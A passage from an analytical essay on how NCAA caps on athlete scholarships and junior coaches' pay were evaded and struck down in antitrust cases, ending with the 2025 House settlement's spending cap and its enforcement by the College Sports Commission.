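Supporters' money had been a problem from the start. In 1950 the NCAA's rules did not specifically cover aid from alumni groups, which apparently provided a good deal of it, according to the Daily Tar Heel (1950). A 1951 installment of The Harvard Crimson's *Egg in Your Beer* reported that a merchant gave every member of the Miami team a $100 suit after it beat Purdue. This was an unusual kind of displacement, because the money still bought athletes but came from someone the cap did not bind. The NCAA later banned such payments, but it could punish only the college and its athletes, not a wealthy alumnus.

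Southern Methodist University (SMU) became the best-known case. Its football team won at least ten games in each season from 1981 to 1984. In August 1985 the NCAA found 36 violations and put the team on probation for three years, SMU's sixth probation since 1958. SMU lost all 30 of its new scholarships for 1986 and 15 for 1987, and had to cut ties with nine supporters.

One of the nine resumed paying players a month later. From September 1985 to December 1986 the players received $50 to $725 a month, and athletic department staff helped pass on the cash. Thirteen players received a total of $47,000 in the 1985–86 school year and eight received a total of $14,000 in the autumn of 1986, according to the University Daily Kansan's *NCAA sanctions ban SMU football from 1987 season* (1987). The NCAA's case record, *Southern Methodist University* (1987), gives the same overall total of about $61,000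 but counts 21 players, apparently by adding the two groups.

The staff had agreed to keep the promises they had made to these players as recruits, but to make none to new recruits. They could not easily stop paying because an unpaid player might talk, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry. Four Methodist bishops investigated for the church that owned the university. They reported that Bill Clements, the chairman of SMU's board and twice governor of Texas, had overruled two senior officials. When the athletic director said that the payments could continue, Clements replied, "then do it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Governor Ordered SMU to Continue Making Improper Payments*.

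David Stanley, a linebacker who had dropped out, exposed the scheme in November 1986 when he told the Dallas television station WFAA that SMU had paid him $25,000 to sign. He said he then received $400 a month and his mother $350, The Battalion (1986) reported. The NCAA had missed earlier payments. Its enforcement director, David Berst, said the NCAA could not have proved the fund existed without evidence from SMU, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SMU Banned From Playing Football in '87* (1987). The investigators had promised witnesses immunity and anonymity to get that evidence.

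The NCAA's members had already voted in June 1985, by 427 to 6 with SMU opposed, for what newspapers called the death penalty. If a college committed two major violations in the same sport within five years, the infractions committee had to close the team for a season or two, or explain why it had not. Members had balked at expelling seven specific colleges in 1950, but they almost unanimously supported a rule that did not name any offenders. A committee of six decided SMU's case. Both SMU and the NCAA's enforcement staff asked for a milder penalty, and the committee refused.

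The NCAA cancelled SMU's 1987 season and limited it to seven games in 1988, all away from home. SMU could award no new football scholarships for 1987–88 and only 15 the next year, and it could have only five assistant coaches instead of eight. Its remaining scholarship players could transfer without sitting out a year. Within three days, more than 180 coaches from other colleges had come to campus to recruit them, according to Sports Illustrated's *Shame on You, SMU* (1987). SMU then chose to cancel the 1988 season.

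The penalty was far larger than the payments. The sanctions deprived SMU of games against Oklahoma and Notre Dame that would have been worth more than $500,000, and Sports Illustrated estimated that the team would have made about $1.2 million a season without them. Much of the harm fell on players who had taken no payments. A member of the infractions committee complained that he could not punish the people responsible because he did not have their names.

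SMU is still the only football program to receive the death penalty, according to the Gainesville Times' *'Death' from above*. By 2011 the NCAA had closed only five teams in any sport for a year or more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Five times the NCAA meted out a 'death penalty'*, and two of those closures came before the 1985 rule. John Lombardi, a former president of the University of Florida, compared the SMU penalty to the atomic bomb and said "now we'll do anything to avoid dropping another one", according to Dodds (2015). The NCAA had repeated part of its 1948 mistake by creating a penalty too destructive to use often.

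The NCAA did use milder penalties regularly. When Texas Christian University found in 1985 that supporters were paying seven of its players, it investigated itself, and the NCAA (1986) substantially reduced its punishment, which still included three years' probation. That gave other colleges a reason to confess, which the Sanity Code had never done. The University of Houston also received three years' probation, for violations from 1978 to 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Houston Football Program Given 3 Years' Probation*, the NCAA said that Houston's former coaches had handed out money too often to remember every occasion. Graduated penalties had not kept colleges within the ceiling, at least in SMU's conference, where six of the nine football teams were either under penalty or under investigation in early 1987.

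### How the ceiling fell

The ceiling rose in a few large steps.

| From | The most a college could give an athlete |
|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing in return for playing |
| 1948 | Tuition on the same terms as other students, and one meal a day in season |
| 1956 | Tuition, fees, room, board and required books |
| 2015 | The full cost of attendance, including travel and other expenses |
| 2021 | The full cost of attendance, plus other benefits related to education |

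In August 2014 the NCAA, already facing a lawsuit that sought a higher ceiling, agreed to let conferences raise it to the full cost of attendance. The five richest conferences did so in January 2015, which raised the ceiling by a few thousand dollars a year at most colleges.

In 2008, Ed O'Bannon, a former basketball star at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw himself in a video game. The character had his build, team and number, but nobody had asked his permission or paid him. He sued the NCAA in 2009, arguing that the colleges had broken antitrust law by agreeing not to pay athletes for the use of their names, images and likenesses.

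American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as ordinary price fixing, without studying their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Courts apply the rule of reason to NCAA rules because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some things. The athletes had to show that the rule harmed competition, and the NCAA then had to show that it also had benefits. If both succeeded, the athletes could still win by proposing a much less restrictive rule that would achieve those benefits about as well.

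Judge Claudia Wilken, who tried the case, found that without the rules colleges would have outbid one another for recruits. The NCAA argued that the rules preserved amateurism, kept competition even, integrated athletes into college life and allowed more colleges to take part. Wilken rejected the argument about even competition, partly because colleges could spend as much as they liked on coaches and facilities. Shifting money there had therefore weakened the ceiling's legal defense as well as its economic effect. The NCAA did not argue that the rules saved money, a defense that another appeals court had already rejected in *Law v. NCAA*, a 1998 case about coaches' pay.

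Wilken accepted that amateurism contributed somewhat to the popularity of college sports, and that very large payments might separate athletes from other students. But she found that neither concern required a ceiling below the cost of attending college. Mark Emmert, the NCAA's president, had testified that covering an athlete's full costs would not violate amateurism. Wilken ordered the NCAA to let colleges cover those costs and put up to $5,000 a year in trust for each player.

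The Ninth Circuit upheld the first order in 2015 and, by two votes to one, struck down the second. The majority called the move from educational expenses to cash "a quantum leap" with no obvious stopping point. It also found that the $5,000 figure rested on an offhand remark by a television consultant, who said that a million dollars would trouble him but $5,000 would not. The richest conferences had already raised their ceiling by then, but the first order stopped the NCAA from lowering it.

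In *Alston*, football and basketball players challenged all of the NCAA's limits on their compensation. The trial court struck down only the limits on education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate or vocational school. The players did not ask the Supreme Court to go further, so in 2021 the justices considered only the education-related limits. They ruled unanimously for the players.

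The justices held that the ordinary rule of reason applied to the NCAA, even though its members were colleges that had to cooperate to hold games. In the 1984 television case, the Court had praised the NCAA's "revered tradition of amateurism," and the NCAA had relied on those words ever since. The justices now called them a passing comment that was not binding. They also held that a group of competitors could not protect a restriction by calling it a feature of their product.

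The NCAA could still cap ordinary scholarships at the full cost of attendance and ban pay unrelated to education. It could also limit cash awards for academic achievement, but not below what it allowed for athletic achievement, then about $6,000, according to the ABA Journal. Individual conferences remained free to set stricter rules. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the remaining bans on pay also raised serious questions, and warned that the "NCAA is not above the law" (Howe, 2021, *In unanimous ruling, Court agrees with athletes that NCAA violated antitrust laws*). Future plaintiffs then knew that at least one justice was receptive.

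Amateurism failed as a defense largely because the NCAA had changed its meaning so often. The NCAA treated a free room as professionalism in 1948 but allowed it as part of a normal scholarship after 1956. Tennis players could win $10,000 in prize money before college and still count as amateurs. NCAA assistance funds sometimes gave individual athletes tens of thousands of dollars above the cost of attendance. A former commissioner of the Southeastern Conference testified that he had "never been clear" on what amateurism meant.

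The NCAA also had little evidence that fans cared about the exact limit. Its economist had interviewed people connected with the NCAA, whom its lawyers had chosen, rather than measuring demand. The players' experts showed that demand had grown markedly even as the NCAA allowed new kinds of compensation. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the NCAA's only remaining justification was amateurism, and it did not seriously dispute that its rules held down pay.

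### What athletes lost

The cost of the ceiling fell mainly on football and men's basketball players, whose games brought in most of the money. Economists have estimated that cost in two ways.

One way is to estimate how much a team's revenue rises when it has one more excellent player. Brown (1993), in *An Estimate of the Rent Generated by a Premium College Football Player*, put the figure at more than $500,000 a year, many times the value of a scholarship. This figure is for stars and is little guide to the value of a reserve. It may also be too high if rich teams attract the best players, because those teams would have earned some of the revenue without them. Even in an open market, a team might not pay a player all the revenue he added.

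The other way is to compare the players' share of revenue with professionals' share. *Who Profits from Amateurism?* (Garthwaite, Keener and colleagues, 2020) used the accounts of college athletic departments and found that football and men's basketball players received less than 7 percent of the revenue from their sports, counting tuition, room, board and living expenses. Players in the National Football League and the National Basketball Association receive about 50 percent, as Matthew Notowidigdo, one of the study's economists, told Chicago Booth Review's *Line of Inquiry* (2021).

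A football team with 85 scholarship players might bring in $40 million a year. If players receive 7 percent of that, each gets about $33,000 in scholarship and expenses. At 50 percent, each would get about $235,000 on average. The difference, about $200,000 a year, is roughly what the ceiling cost each player. Professionals won their share through unions, which college athletes did not have, so the true loss may be smaller. A later review, *On the value of a premium college football player*, finds some evidence that colleges kept most of the value their top athletes produced, but considerable uncertainty about the amount.

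Colleges spent part of the money on sports that lose money, such as most women's teams and the smaller men's ones. *Revenue Redistribution in Big-Time College Sports*, an NBER summary of work by Garthwaite and colleagues, reports that football and basketball players are more likely to come from poorer families, and athletes in the subsidized sports from affluent ones. So the ceiling moved money from players to colleges and, on average, from poorer students to richer ones.

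## The cap on junior coaches' pay, and where the saved money went

Even with limits on what they could offer players, colleges could still outbid each other for coaches, so the NCAA limited coaching staffs as well. Coaches were professionals, so the NCAA could not appeal to amateurism and had to defend these limits mainly as a way to save money.

### Alabama's fourteen assistants

The Chicago convention of August 1975, which lowered the football scholarship limit to 95, also limited coaching staffs from the following August. NCAA News reported that a top-level football team could have a head coach, eight full-time assistants and two part-time ones. The University of Alabama had 14 full-time football assistants. It made one of them, Lawrence Hennessey, a part-time coach after 16 years in the job, and his basic pay fell from $20,000 a year to $2,100. He and Wendell Hudson, a basketball assistant,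 sued the NCAA.

They lost in September 1976 before Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama. The Fifth Circuit adopted his whole opinion in *Hennessey v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1977). Pointer thought the limit looked rather like an agreement to divide up a market, which courts normally condemn outright. But he applied the rule of reason instead, "with some trepidation," because of the NCAA's educational purposes. He accepted that the limit was an "economy measure" but thought its basic aim was to protect competition, because successful programs kept expanding and the strain of keeping up might have driven other colleges out.

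Pointer heard the evidence only a month after the staff limit took effect, too early to know how well it would work. He predicted that it would help, admitted that this was close to speculation, and left it to the coaches to prove otherwise. They had suggested that the NCAA limit what a college paid its assistants instead of how many it hired. Pointer answered that a pay limit would be no less restrictive. A state judge in Oklahoma had meanwhile let the University of Oklahoma ignore the staff limit, after the university argued that it broke state antitrust law.

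For most colleges the cut was small. The coaches' expert estimated that the 137 colleges with top-level football had employed a total of 111 assistants over the limit, an average of less than one each. Alabama had seven more than the limit.

### A coach for $16,000

By the late 1980s a Division I basketball team could have three full-time coaches and two part-time ones, and the NCAA capped the part-timers' pay at about the value of a graduate scholarship. Many part-timers earned $60,000 or $70,000 anyway, according to the Tenth Circuit's 1998 decision in *Law v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, because athletic departments gave them well-paid work at summer camps or found them second jobs teaching physical education. Budgets were already strained in 1985, when 42 percent of Division I schools reported an athletic deficit and the average deficit was $824,000.

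In January 1989 the NCAA set up a Cost Reduction Committee, whose chairman called its work a "gigantic attempt to save intercollegiate athletics from itself." The committee assumed that no college could safely cut spending alone. Doug Single, the athletic director at Southern Methodist, said that every coach he knew believed he was "just one weight machine away from the Orange Bowl," according to Athletic Business' *Restructuring for Cost-Containment in College Athletics* (1989). Mike Lude of the University of Washington said that people were always willing to cut coaching staffs, but not in their own sport.

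The committee published its recommendations in *Athletics reform movement proceeding on schedule* (The NCAA News, 1990). It described personnel as the largest expense in athletic budgets and proposed extending staff limits from football and basketball to every sport. Each staff would include at least one "restricted-earnings coach," a new category that would bring beginners into the profession and hold down pay.

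The eventual limit was $12,000 for the academic year and $4,000 for the summer, roughly what graduate assistants had received. According to The NCAA News' *NCAA appeal possible in $67 million judgment* (1998), the members added the summer limit in 1992 because some colleges had kept experienced coaches and supplemented their salaries with highly paid summer work.

The main rule had passed in January 1991 by roughly 85 percent to 15, according to Athletic Business' *Out of Cost Control*. Donna Lopiano of Texas, one of the critics, warned that colleges would fire their most recent hires, many of them women and minorities, as the Los Angeles Times' *University Presidents Make Their Presence Felt in NCAA* (1991) reported.

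Established coaches stayed in the junior jobs at $16,000 a year, so beginners did not get them. The coaches tried to get NCAA members to change the rule and sued when that failed, according to The NCAA News (1999).

### Why saving money was no defense

Five men's basketball coaches brought the leading case. Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled in their favor in 1995 without a trial, and the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, upheld her decision in January 1998.

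The Tenth Circuit also applied the rule of reason, but in a shortened form called a "quick look." In the full version, the coaches might have had to define the market for their work and show that the colleges had power over it. The NCAA wanted to argue those points. It said that restricted-earnings jobs made up at most 8 percent of the market for men's basketball coaches, which in its view included high schools and professional teams. The judges held that three facts were enough without that proof: the colleges had agreed on a price, the agreement worked, and the price was lower than the market would have set.

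The NCAA then had to show that the rule helped competition. Its simplest argument was that the rule saved money, but the judges replied that "cost-cutting by itself is not a valid procompetitive justification." Any group of buyers can save money by agreeing to pay less, so this defense would excuse every buyers' cartel. The NCAA had also wanted to stop colleges from "keeping up with the Joneses." The judges saw this as competition, and antitrust law does not let a court ask whether competition is bad. Under their reasoning, a court is unlikely to accept the argument that a spending race is wasteful, even if the economics is sound.

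The NCAA also argued that colleges had to cut costs to keep competitive college sports alive. The judges doubted that this could justify price fixing even if it were true, and they saw no evidence that the pay limit would reduce any college's deficit. A college could spend the saved salary on equipment or another coach. The possibility that savings would be spent elsewhere weakened the NCAA's defense, as it later did in the *O'Bannon* case over scholarships.

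The claim that the rule kept competition even also failed. The committee had tried only to avoid disturbing the existing balance, and the judges suspected that the cap might favor strong programs. An experienced coach might accept $16,000 for the prestige of working at Duke or North Carolina. Without the cap, a lesser program could have hired the same coach by offering a better salary.

The NCAA relied heavily on *Hennessey*. The Tenth Circuit answered that *Hennessey* concerned the number of coaches, not their pay, and that Pointer should have made the NCAA justify its rule instead of waiting to see how it turned out. The limits on staff size survived because the five coaches had not challenged them.

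### What the rule cost the colleges

In May 1998 a jury put the coaches' losses at $22.3 million, which antitrust law automatically triples. The NCAA had claimed that only 59 coaches were affected and that they had lost less than $1 million. According to The NCAA News' *Restricted-earnings case settled for $54 million* (1999), the NCAA settled in March 1999 for $54.5 million, to cover about 2,000 coaches. Sixteen months before the settlement, the coaches had offered in writing to settle for $46.75 million.

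If the jury was right, the rule saved the colleges about $22 million and cost them more than twice that. The savings per coach also appear modest. Basketball coaches accounted for $11.2 million of the total, or about $12,000 per coach each season, assuming one coach at each of about 310 colleges for three seasons. On that estimate, the typical coach would have earned about $28,000 in an open market, far less than the $60,000 salaries that had alarmed the committee.

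Brown (1999) reported in *Division I CEOs agree on restricted-earnings payment plan* that the NCAA covered the bill by taking a third from its reserves, a third from money it would have distributed to Division I schools, and a third in equal shares from all 310 of those schools. Smaller schools thought they should pay little or nothing. Larger ones pointed out that the smaller schools had voted for the rule, according to Sports Business Daily's *TIME TO PAY UP NCAAS COST OF RESTRICTED EARNINGS CASE* (1999).

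The limits on staff size later became expensive too. A 1992 bylaw created a class of "volunteer" coaches whom colleges could not pay, and the NCAA repealed it only in 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *7,718 volunteer NCAA coaches get $303M back pay in settlement*. Volunteers sued, arguing that the NCAA allowed so few paid positions that anyone else who wanted to coach had to work for nothing. Baseball coaches settled for $49.25 million. In May 2026 a court gave final approval to a $303 million settlement for coaches in other sports, according to Bloomberg Law's *NCAA Gets Final Approval of $303 Million Settlement With Coaches* (2026). The NCAA denied wrongdoing, and the settlements did not resolve whether a limit on the number of coaches alone would be legal.

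### Money that moved

The clearest shifts of money were within coaching. When the NCAA capped part-time salaries, coaches earned the difference at summer camps. Some colleges responded to a cap on academic-year pay by moving the money to the summer. Colleges would probably not have made these arrangements without a cap, so they are good evidence that the caps caused the shifts, but they don't show how much money moved in total.

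The staff limits also did not cover strength coaches, academic counselors and recruiting coordinators who worked for a whole athletic department. NCAA president Albert Witte said in 1990 that colleges and conferences were already adding staff for academic support and rules compliance, and that no one seemed to know what to do about it.

It is harder to establish whether the scholarship limits pushed money toward head coaches and stadiums on a large scale. Division I athletic budgets did rise about 25 percent in real terms between 1995 and 2001, more than twice as fast as university budgets, according to the Knight Commission's *Challenging the Myth* (2004). Pay came to account for about a third of athletic spending, and facilities and equipment for a fifth, Higher Ed Dive reported. By 2023, football coaches were the highest-paid public employees in 31 states, according to the Manhattan Institute's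 *Checkbooks vs Textbooks*. Football and men's basketball players received only the small share of revenue that Garthwaite and colleagues measured.

We would expect this pattern if a cap on players' pay diverted money to other spending. But television income was growing in the same years, and colleges might have spent it on coaches and stadiums anyway.

### An arms race, or just more money?

In *Challenging the Myth*, Robert Frank, the economist who had praised the scholarship limits, compared college sports to an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both have to pay. The runner-up always does better by raising the bid, so the bidding can pass a dollar. Frank concluded that if all colleges cut their spending together, the games would be just as good.

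Fort (2016) argues in *College Athletics Spending* that there is no such race. University leaders set the athletic department's budget, as they do the chemistry department's, and the department spends what it gets. At the top level of football, average revenue and average spending both grew by 4.6 percent a year in real terms up to 2003. After that, median revenue and median spending both grew by 5.6 percent a year. In Fort's view, spending grew because revenue did, and a cap would only make college sports worse.

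The match between revenue and spending is weak evidence against a spending race, because Fort counts the university's own subsidy as revenue. The two would match even if a race were forcing universities to pay larger subsidies. Stronger evidence is that eight colleges joined the top level, or were about to, between 2013 and 2015. They would probably have stayed out if coming second were as ruinous as it is in the dollar auction.

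Fort also concedes that annual operating accounts would not show a race in capital spending. The NCAA's *Empirical Effects of Collegiate Athletics*, a study by outside economists, has the same gap. It found no compelling evidence that an arms race was eroding higher education, at least as far as operating budgets were concerned, according to The NCAA News (2003). New stadiums and training centers are among the first places to look for money that colleges could not offer to players.

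Hoffer, Humphreys and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in NCAA Athletic Spending*, ran what they describe as the first formal test, using the accounts of public Division I colleges from 2006 to 2011. Average spending in those years grew by about 3 percent a year after inflation in the Atlantic Coast Conference and 6.2 percent in the Southeastern. They found that a college's spending followed both its own revenue and the spending of the other colleges in its conference. So Frank and Fort may each be partly right. The result is good evidence that rivals' spending moves together, but weaker evidence that one college's spending causes another's, because members of a conference share television contracts, among other things.

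Cheslock and Knight offer a way to combine the two explanations. In their model, television money goes mostly to a few prominent programs, which spend it. Other colleges then spend more to keep up, but without new income they have to raise student fees or subsidies. The growth in the 1990s fits this account. The NCAA News (2004) reported that since 1993 operating expenses had risen by more than 70 percent at colleges in the top level of football and by a similar proportion one level down. They had about doubled at Division I colleges outside both levels.

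None of these studies isolates the effect of the caps, because every college in Division I faced much the same ones. To isolate it, a study would need colleges under different limits, or a limit that changed while little else did. I think the evidence is therefore too weak to blame the caps for the race.

 Television money and rivalry could have driven up spending without them.

Without the caps, colleges would probably have competed just as hard, but athletes would have received more of what colleges spent. In the raffle model, competitors keep whatever a cap saves them. But an athletic department has no owners to pay, and if it spends all its income, as Fort and Hoffer et al. both find, a dollar it cannot offer a player goes to something else. An AI company could at least return the money to its investors.

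Recent changes offer a rough test. If the old ceiling pushed money into buildings, the looser rules that now let star quarterbacks sign contracts worth millions of dollars should draw some of it back out. AthleticDirectorU's *Rethinking The Rising Expenses In College Athletics And The Non-Profit Paradox* predicts that colleges will keep moving money out of facilities and extras for players. This is an industry forecast, not a measurement, and the Manhattan Institute still describes tremendous growth in coaches' salaries.

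## The 2025 settlement that replaced scholarship limits with a spending cap

On June 6, 2025, Judge Claudia Wilken, who had tried *O'Bannon*, approved the settlement of *House v. NCAA*, another antitrust suit by athletes. Colleges that accepted its terms no longer had to limit the number of scholarships, and they could pay athletes directly, up to a yearly cap on the total. The cap covers several kinds of payment, so a college gains little by moving money from one kind to another. Payments from people outside the college have been much harder to limit.

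The settlement also provides $2.8 billion over ten years for athletes who competed from 2016 to 2024 without being paid for the use of their names, images and likenesses, as the lawyers Dulberg, Diamond and colleagues (2025) explain in *Final Approval for House v. NCAA Settlement Brings New Era, More Litigation*.

Each Division I college could choose whether to opt in, but its choice had to cover all its sports, according to the NCAA's *Q&A* (2026). In the first season, 319 of 365 colleges opted in, according to the Associated Press article *Sobering details on first year of NIL payouts by athletic programs* (Pells, 2026).

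Those colleges took on roster limits, which count every player on a team, with or without a scholarship. The limit in football is 105. Under the old rules, a team could have 85 players on scholarship and any number of walk-ons. A team with 85 scholarship players and 40 walk-ons could now offer 20 more scholarships but would have to drop 20 players. According to Ropes & Gray's *House v. NCAA Settlement Approved* (2025), athletes who lost their places in 2024–25 because of the new limits, or would have lost them in 2025–26, do not count toward a roster limit for the rest of their college careers.

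Crowell & Moring's *House Settlement Approved* puts the expected number of additional scholarships at more than 115,000. That would average over 300 per Division I college, which looks more like the number the rules allow than the number colleges will pay for. The University of North Carolina, which belongs to one of the richest conferences, planned to add 194.

### How large the pool is

The cap is 22 percent of the average revenue that colleges in the richest conferences earn from certain athletic sources. In 2025–26 it came to $20.5 million, which implies an average of about $93 million. Every college has the same cap in dollars, whatever its own revenue. A college that earns $200 million from these sources can therefore share only about 10 percent of it, while one that earns $40 million could in principle share half.

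Dulberg and colleagues describe the cap as rising by 4 percent a year for ten years, but it has risen faster. Pells puts the 2026–27 cap at $21.58 million, an increase of 5.3 percent; a 4 percent increase would have made it $21.3 million. Crowell & Moring expects the cap to reach $32.9 million by 2034–35, compared with $29.2 million if it rose by 4 percent every year. The difference is probably due to expected growth in the revenue used to calculate the cap. A cap tied to its members' income rises as they earn more, so it is better at sharing revenue than at ending a spending race.

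In the first year, 68 colleges reached the cap or came within 5 percent of it. The College Sports Commission, the new body that enforces the settlement's rules on pay, withheld their names in its court filings. But the four richest conferences, known as the Power Four (the Atlantic Coast, Big Ten, Big 12 and Southeastern), also have exactly 68 colleges. People in college sports had expected all of those colleges to spend the maximum to avoid falling behind. The raffle model also predicts that equal rivals will spend the maximum under a tight cap.

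The 307 colleges paid $1.77 billion to 34,915 athletes, an average of about $51,000 each. If the $1.77 billion includes everything that counts toward the cap, the 68 big spenders paid at least three quarters of it, and the other 239 colleges averaged less than $2 million. Pay also differed greatly between sports. Most colleges at the top level of football planned to give football players 70 to 75 percent of the money, according to Front Office Sports' *The Year Schools Paid Their Players*.

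### Ninety-five scholarships or 105

Only scholarships beyond the old limits count toward the spending cap, and at most $2.5 million of their value counts each year, according to Front Office Sports' *Most Power Conference Sports Won't See Revenue-Sharing Dollars*. A football coach with 105 roster places might therefore award only 95 scholarships.

Suppose that a full scholarship is worth $50,000, the team already had 85, and the college has added no scholarships in other sports.

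| | 95 scholarships | 105 scholarships |
|---|---|---|
| New scholarships | 10 | 20 |
| Players without a scholarship | 10 | 0 |
| Amount that counts against the pool | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Left in the pool for other payments | $20 million | $19.5 million |

By stopping at 95 scholarships, the coach keeps $500,000 that could go toward a better quarterback. The last ten scholarships are worth awarding only if they would help the team more than spending the money that way.

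The old scholarship limits did not let colleges choose their own mix of scholarships and pay. A college with 85 football scholarships could not buy an 86th at any price, and if it awarded only 80, it could not turn the other five into pay. A cap on total spending lets a college decide how much of each item to have, though a college at the cap must cut one item to spend more on another. It also removes much of the reason to shift spending among the covered items to get around the limit, because each dollar counts the same against the cap.

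New scholarships count against the settlement's cap only up to $2.5 million, which is 50 scholarships at $50,000 each. Any beyond that cost the college money but don't reduce what it can spend under the cap. North Carolina's 194 new scholarships would cost about $9.7 million at that price. If most of those are in other sports, they would exceed the $2.5 million on their own, so the football coach would gain no room under the cap by stopping at 95.

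The academic awards that colleges could give after *Alston* also count toward the cap, up to another $2.5 million. A college that reaches both limits has $15.5 million left to pay athletes directly.

A single pool also lets each college's athletic director, rather than the NCAA, decide how to divide the money among sports. In mid-June 2025, David Mullins, head of the college tennis coaches' association, told Front Office Sports that he had not heard of any Division I college planning to pay its tennis players from the pool, but several coaches expected more scholarships.

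The pool limits only the total that a college itself gives its athletes, so it does not cover coaches' salaries or buildings.

### Money from outside the college

In July 2021 the NCAA began to let athletes accept money from third parties for the use of their names, images and likenesses (NIL). Some of these deals are ordinary advertising. Others come from collectives, groups of supporters who pool their money to pay one college's athletes. The change allowed supporters who had secretly paid players in cash to pay them openly under contract.

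Under the settlement, the NCAA can restrict payments from an "associated entity", but it cannot ban endorsement payments from anyone else. According to Steptoe's *Federal Court Draws a Procedural Line in the Battle Over NIL Enforcement*, the term covers any group that exists largely to support one college's teams, anyone who has given that college more than $50,000 over a lifetime, and anyone who has helped to recruit or keep its athletes. It also covers businesses affiliated with these people and groups, unless the businesses are publicly traded.

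The power conferences, rather than the NCAA, created the College Sports Commission to apply these rules. Its first chief executive is Bryan Seeley, a former Major League Baseball executive. The NCAA's president, Charlie Baker, said the change would let the association leave behind some enforcement that "wasn't working well", according to Front Office Sports' *Federal Judge Approves House v. NCAA Settlement Allowing College Athlete Pay*.

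Athletes must report outside deals to the Commission's online clearinghouse, NIL Go, once they add up to $600. The Commission checks whether each deal has a valid business purpose, such as selling something, and whether the pay is within a reasonable range. By May 1, 2026, it had cleared more than 26,000 deals worth $242.3 million, an average of about $9,300.

Both tests require judgment, and the Commission has already loosened the one for pay. In June 2026 it exempted deals of up to $15,000 (previously $2,500) from that test, until an athlete's deals with associated entities total more than $50,000 (previously $15,000) in a school year. It also switched its statistics from confidence intervals to prediction intervals, according to Crowell & Moring's *Special Master Denies Motion to Exclude MMRs and Brand Sponsors* (2026).

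That second change could matter a good deal. Suppose 25 comparable athletes earn $20,000 on average from similar deals, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how precisely we know the average, runs from about $16,000 to $24,000. The 95 percent prediction interval, which shows where one more athlete's pay is likely to fall, runs from zero to about $41,000. A $35,000 deal would look excessive judged by the confidence interval and normal judged by the prediction interval.

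The Commission won the first arbitration, which concerned its rejection of deals between University of Nebraska football players and Playfly, the company that manages the university's media and sponsorship rights. In May 2026 the arbitrator agreed that the deals fell under the Commission's authority and upheld the rejection, as WTOP's *College Sports Commission wins key NIL arbitration* (2026) reported.

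The athletes' lawyers had asked the court to declare that media-rights companies and sponsors were never associated entities. The NCAA and the conferences replied that this would open an "easy end-run" around the cap. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, who handles disputes over the settlement, refused the request in June. He pointed out that some media-rights companies had put their own staff in athletic department offices or paid athletes before finding a sponsor.

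Wilken let this ruling stand in August. She also held that the court could hear challenges to how the Commission interprets the settlement, and that the athletes' lawyers could ask for information about its investigations. The Commission therefore kept its authority, but it may have to establish the facts about each company and defend its reasoning before a judge, whereas the NCAA only had to count scholarships to enforce a scholarship limit.

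Pells writes that outside deals often took colleges well beyond the cap. Nobody has published a reliable total for these excess payments, and the clearinghouse's figure leaves out deals that athletes did not report.

Agents offer another way around the cap. In a June 2026 memo, *NIL Deal Review & Agent Agreements*, the College Sports Commission said it was investigating reports that collectives had paid agents' fees on athletes' behalf. It had also heard that agents were asking colleges for "consulting agreements", which could be used to pass money to athletes.

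A federal court had approved the cap and a specialist body was there to enforce it, but the cap still depended on money that the colleges did not formally control. A college can promise to spend no more than $20.5 million, but it cannot promise that for a car dealer who wants the team to win. Similarly, a limit on the chips an AI lab owns would not by itself cover the chips it rents. The Commission can reject the dealer's contract or punish the college, but only if it learns about the payment and shows that the dealer has a close enough tie to the college.

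### The agreement that 68 colleges had to sign

The Commission also needed the colleges to accept its penalties. In November 2025 it sent them an 11-page agreement to give up the right to sue the Commission and to let it punish them for breaking the rules on pay. The agreement would take effect only if all 68 Power Four colleges signed, and the conferences asked them to sign by December 3, according to Associated Press' *Schools receive landmark 'University Participation Agreement' from college sports enforcement arm* (2025).

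The agreement required all 68 colleges to sign, so no college would be bound while a rival stayed free, but this also gave every college a veto.

Texas Tech objected publicly, and Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, wrote to universities in the state urging them not to sign. On the day of the deadline, the Tennessee Attorney General (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, announced that he and the attorneys general of seven other states also opposed the agreement. They objected that it would send disputes to arbitration and stop universities from assisting lawful state inquiries. They wrote that discouraging law enforcement was something to expect from "drug cartels and gangsters". Many Power Four colleges are public, so they could not easily ignore these officials' legal advice.

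The deadline passed without all the signatures, according to Front Office Sports' *College Sports Enforcement Up in the Air As Participant Agreement Delayed*. In May 2026 the Big 12 became the first of the four conferences to have all its members, including Texas Tech, agree to sign. Its commissioner, Brett Yormark, said of the other conferences that "they all say they want rules and enforcement, but they haven't signed", according to the Associated Press's *Big 12 becoming first Power Four conference to have all members agree*.

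The conferences had also disagreed about penalties. The agreement listed none, and Big Ten officials hesitated to accept bans from postseason games, according to CBS Sports' *College Sports Commission sends participation agreement to Power Four conferences*. The conferences settled on allowing such bans only in limited circumstances. Some people in the industry had discussed paying players through outside deals without submitting the deals to the clearinghouse, which is a reasonable risk for a college that doubts anyone will punish it.

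In October 2026 the Commission was questioning five to ten Power Four colleges about breaking the cap or using outside payments to get around it. A person familiar with the process told the Associated Press that this did not necessarily mean full investigations (Pells, 2026, *College watchdog eyeing possible NIL violations at between 5-10 Power Four schools*). The group included several contenders for the national championship playoff (Talty, 2026, *Multiple Power Four programs face College Sports Commission investigations*). By early December there were no public reports of a penalty for breaking the cap.

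Defenders of the system say it is too young to judge. Yormark called the Commission a startup "not even 12 months old" and expected it to make adjustments. In the University of Arizona's *A necessary step forward for college athletics*, four university presidents, one from each power conference, urged their colleagues to sign and argued that the previous model no longer worked. Seeley said in January 2026 that Congress might eventually strengthen the Commission, but nobody knew when, and colleges could help themselves in the meantime by signing (Associated Press' *'Time to stick out your neck,' college CEO tells schools*).

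They have a point, because the NCAA's own enforcement took years to become established after the Sanity Code failed. The Commission has won its only reported arbitration, and the court has so far refused to narrow its authority. The Commission's newness can explain slow investigations and unsettled definitions. It does less to explain why colleges are reluctant to sign, and it doesn't explain why independent sponsors can pay athletes, because the settlement guarantees that right.

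### Asking Congress for protection

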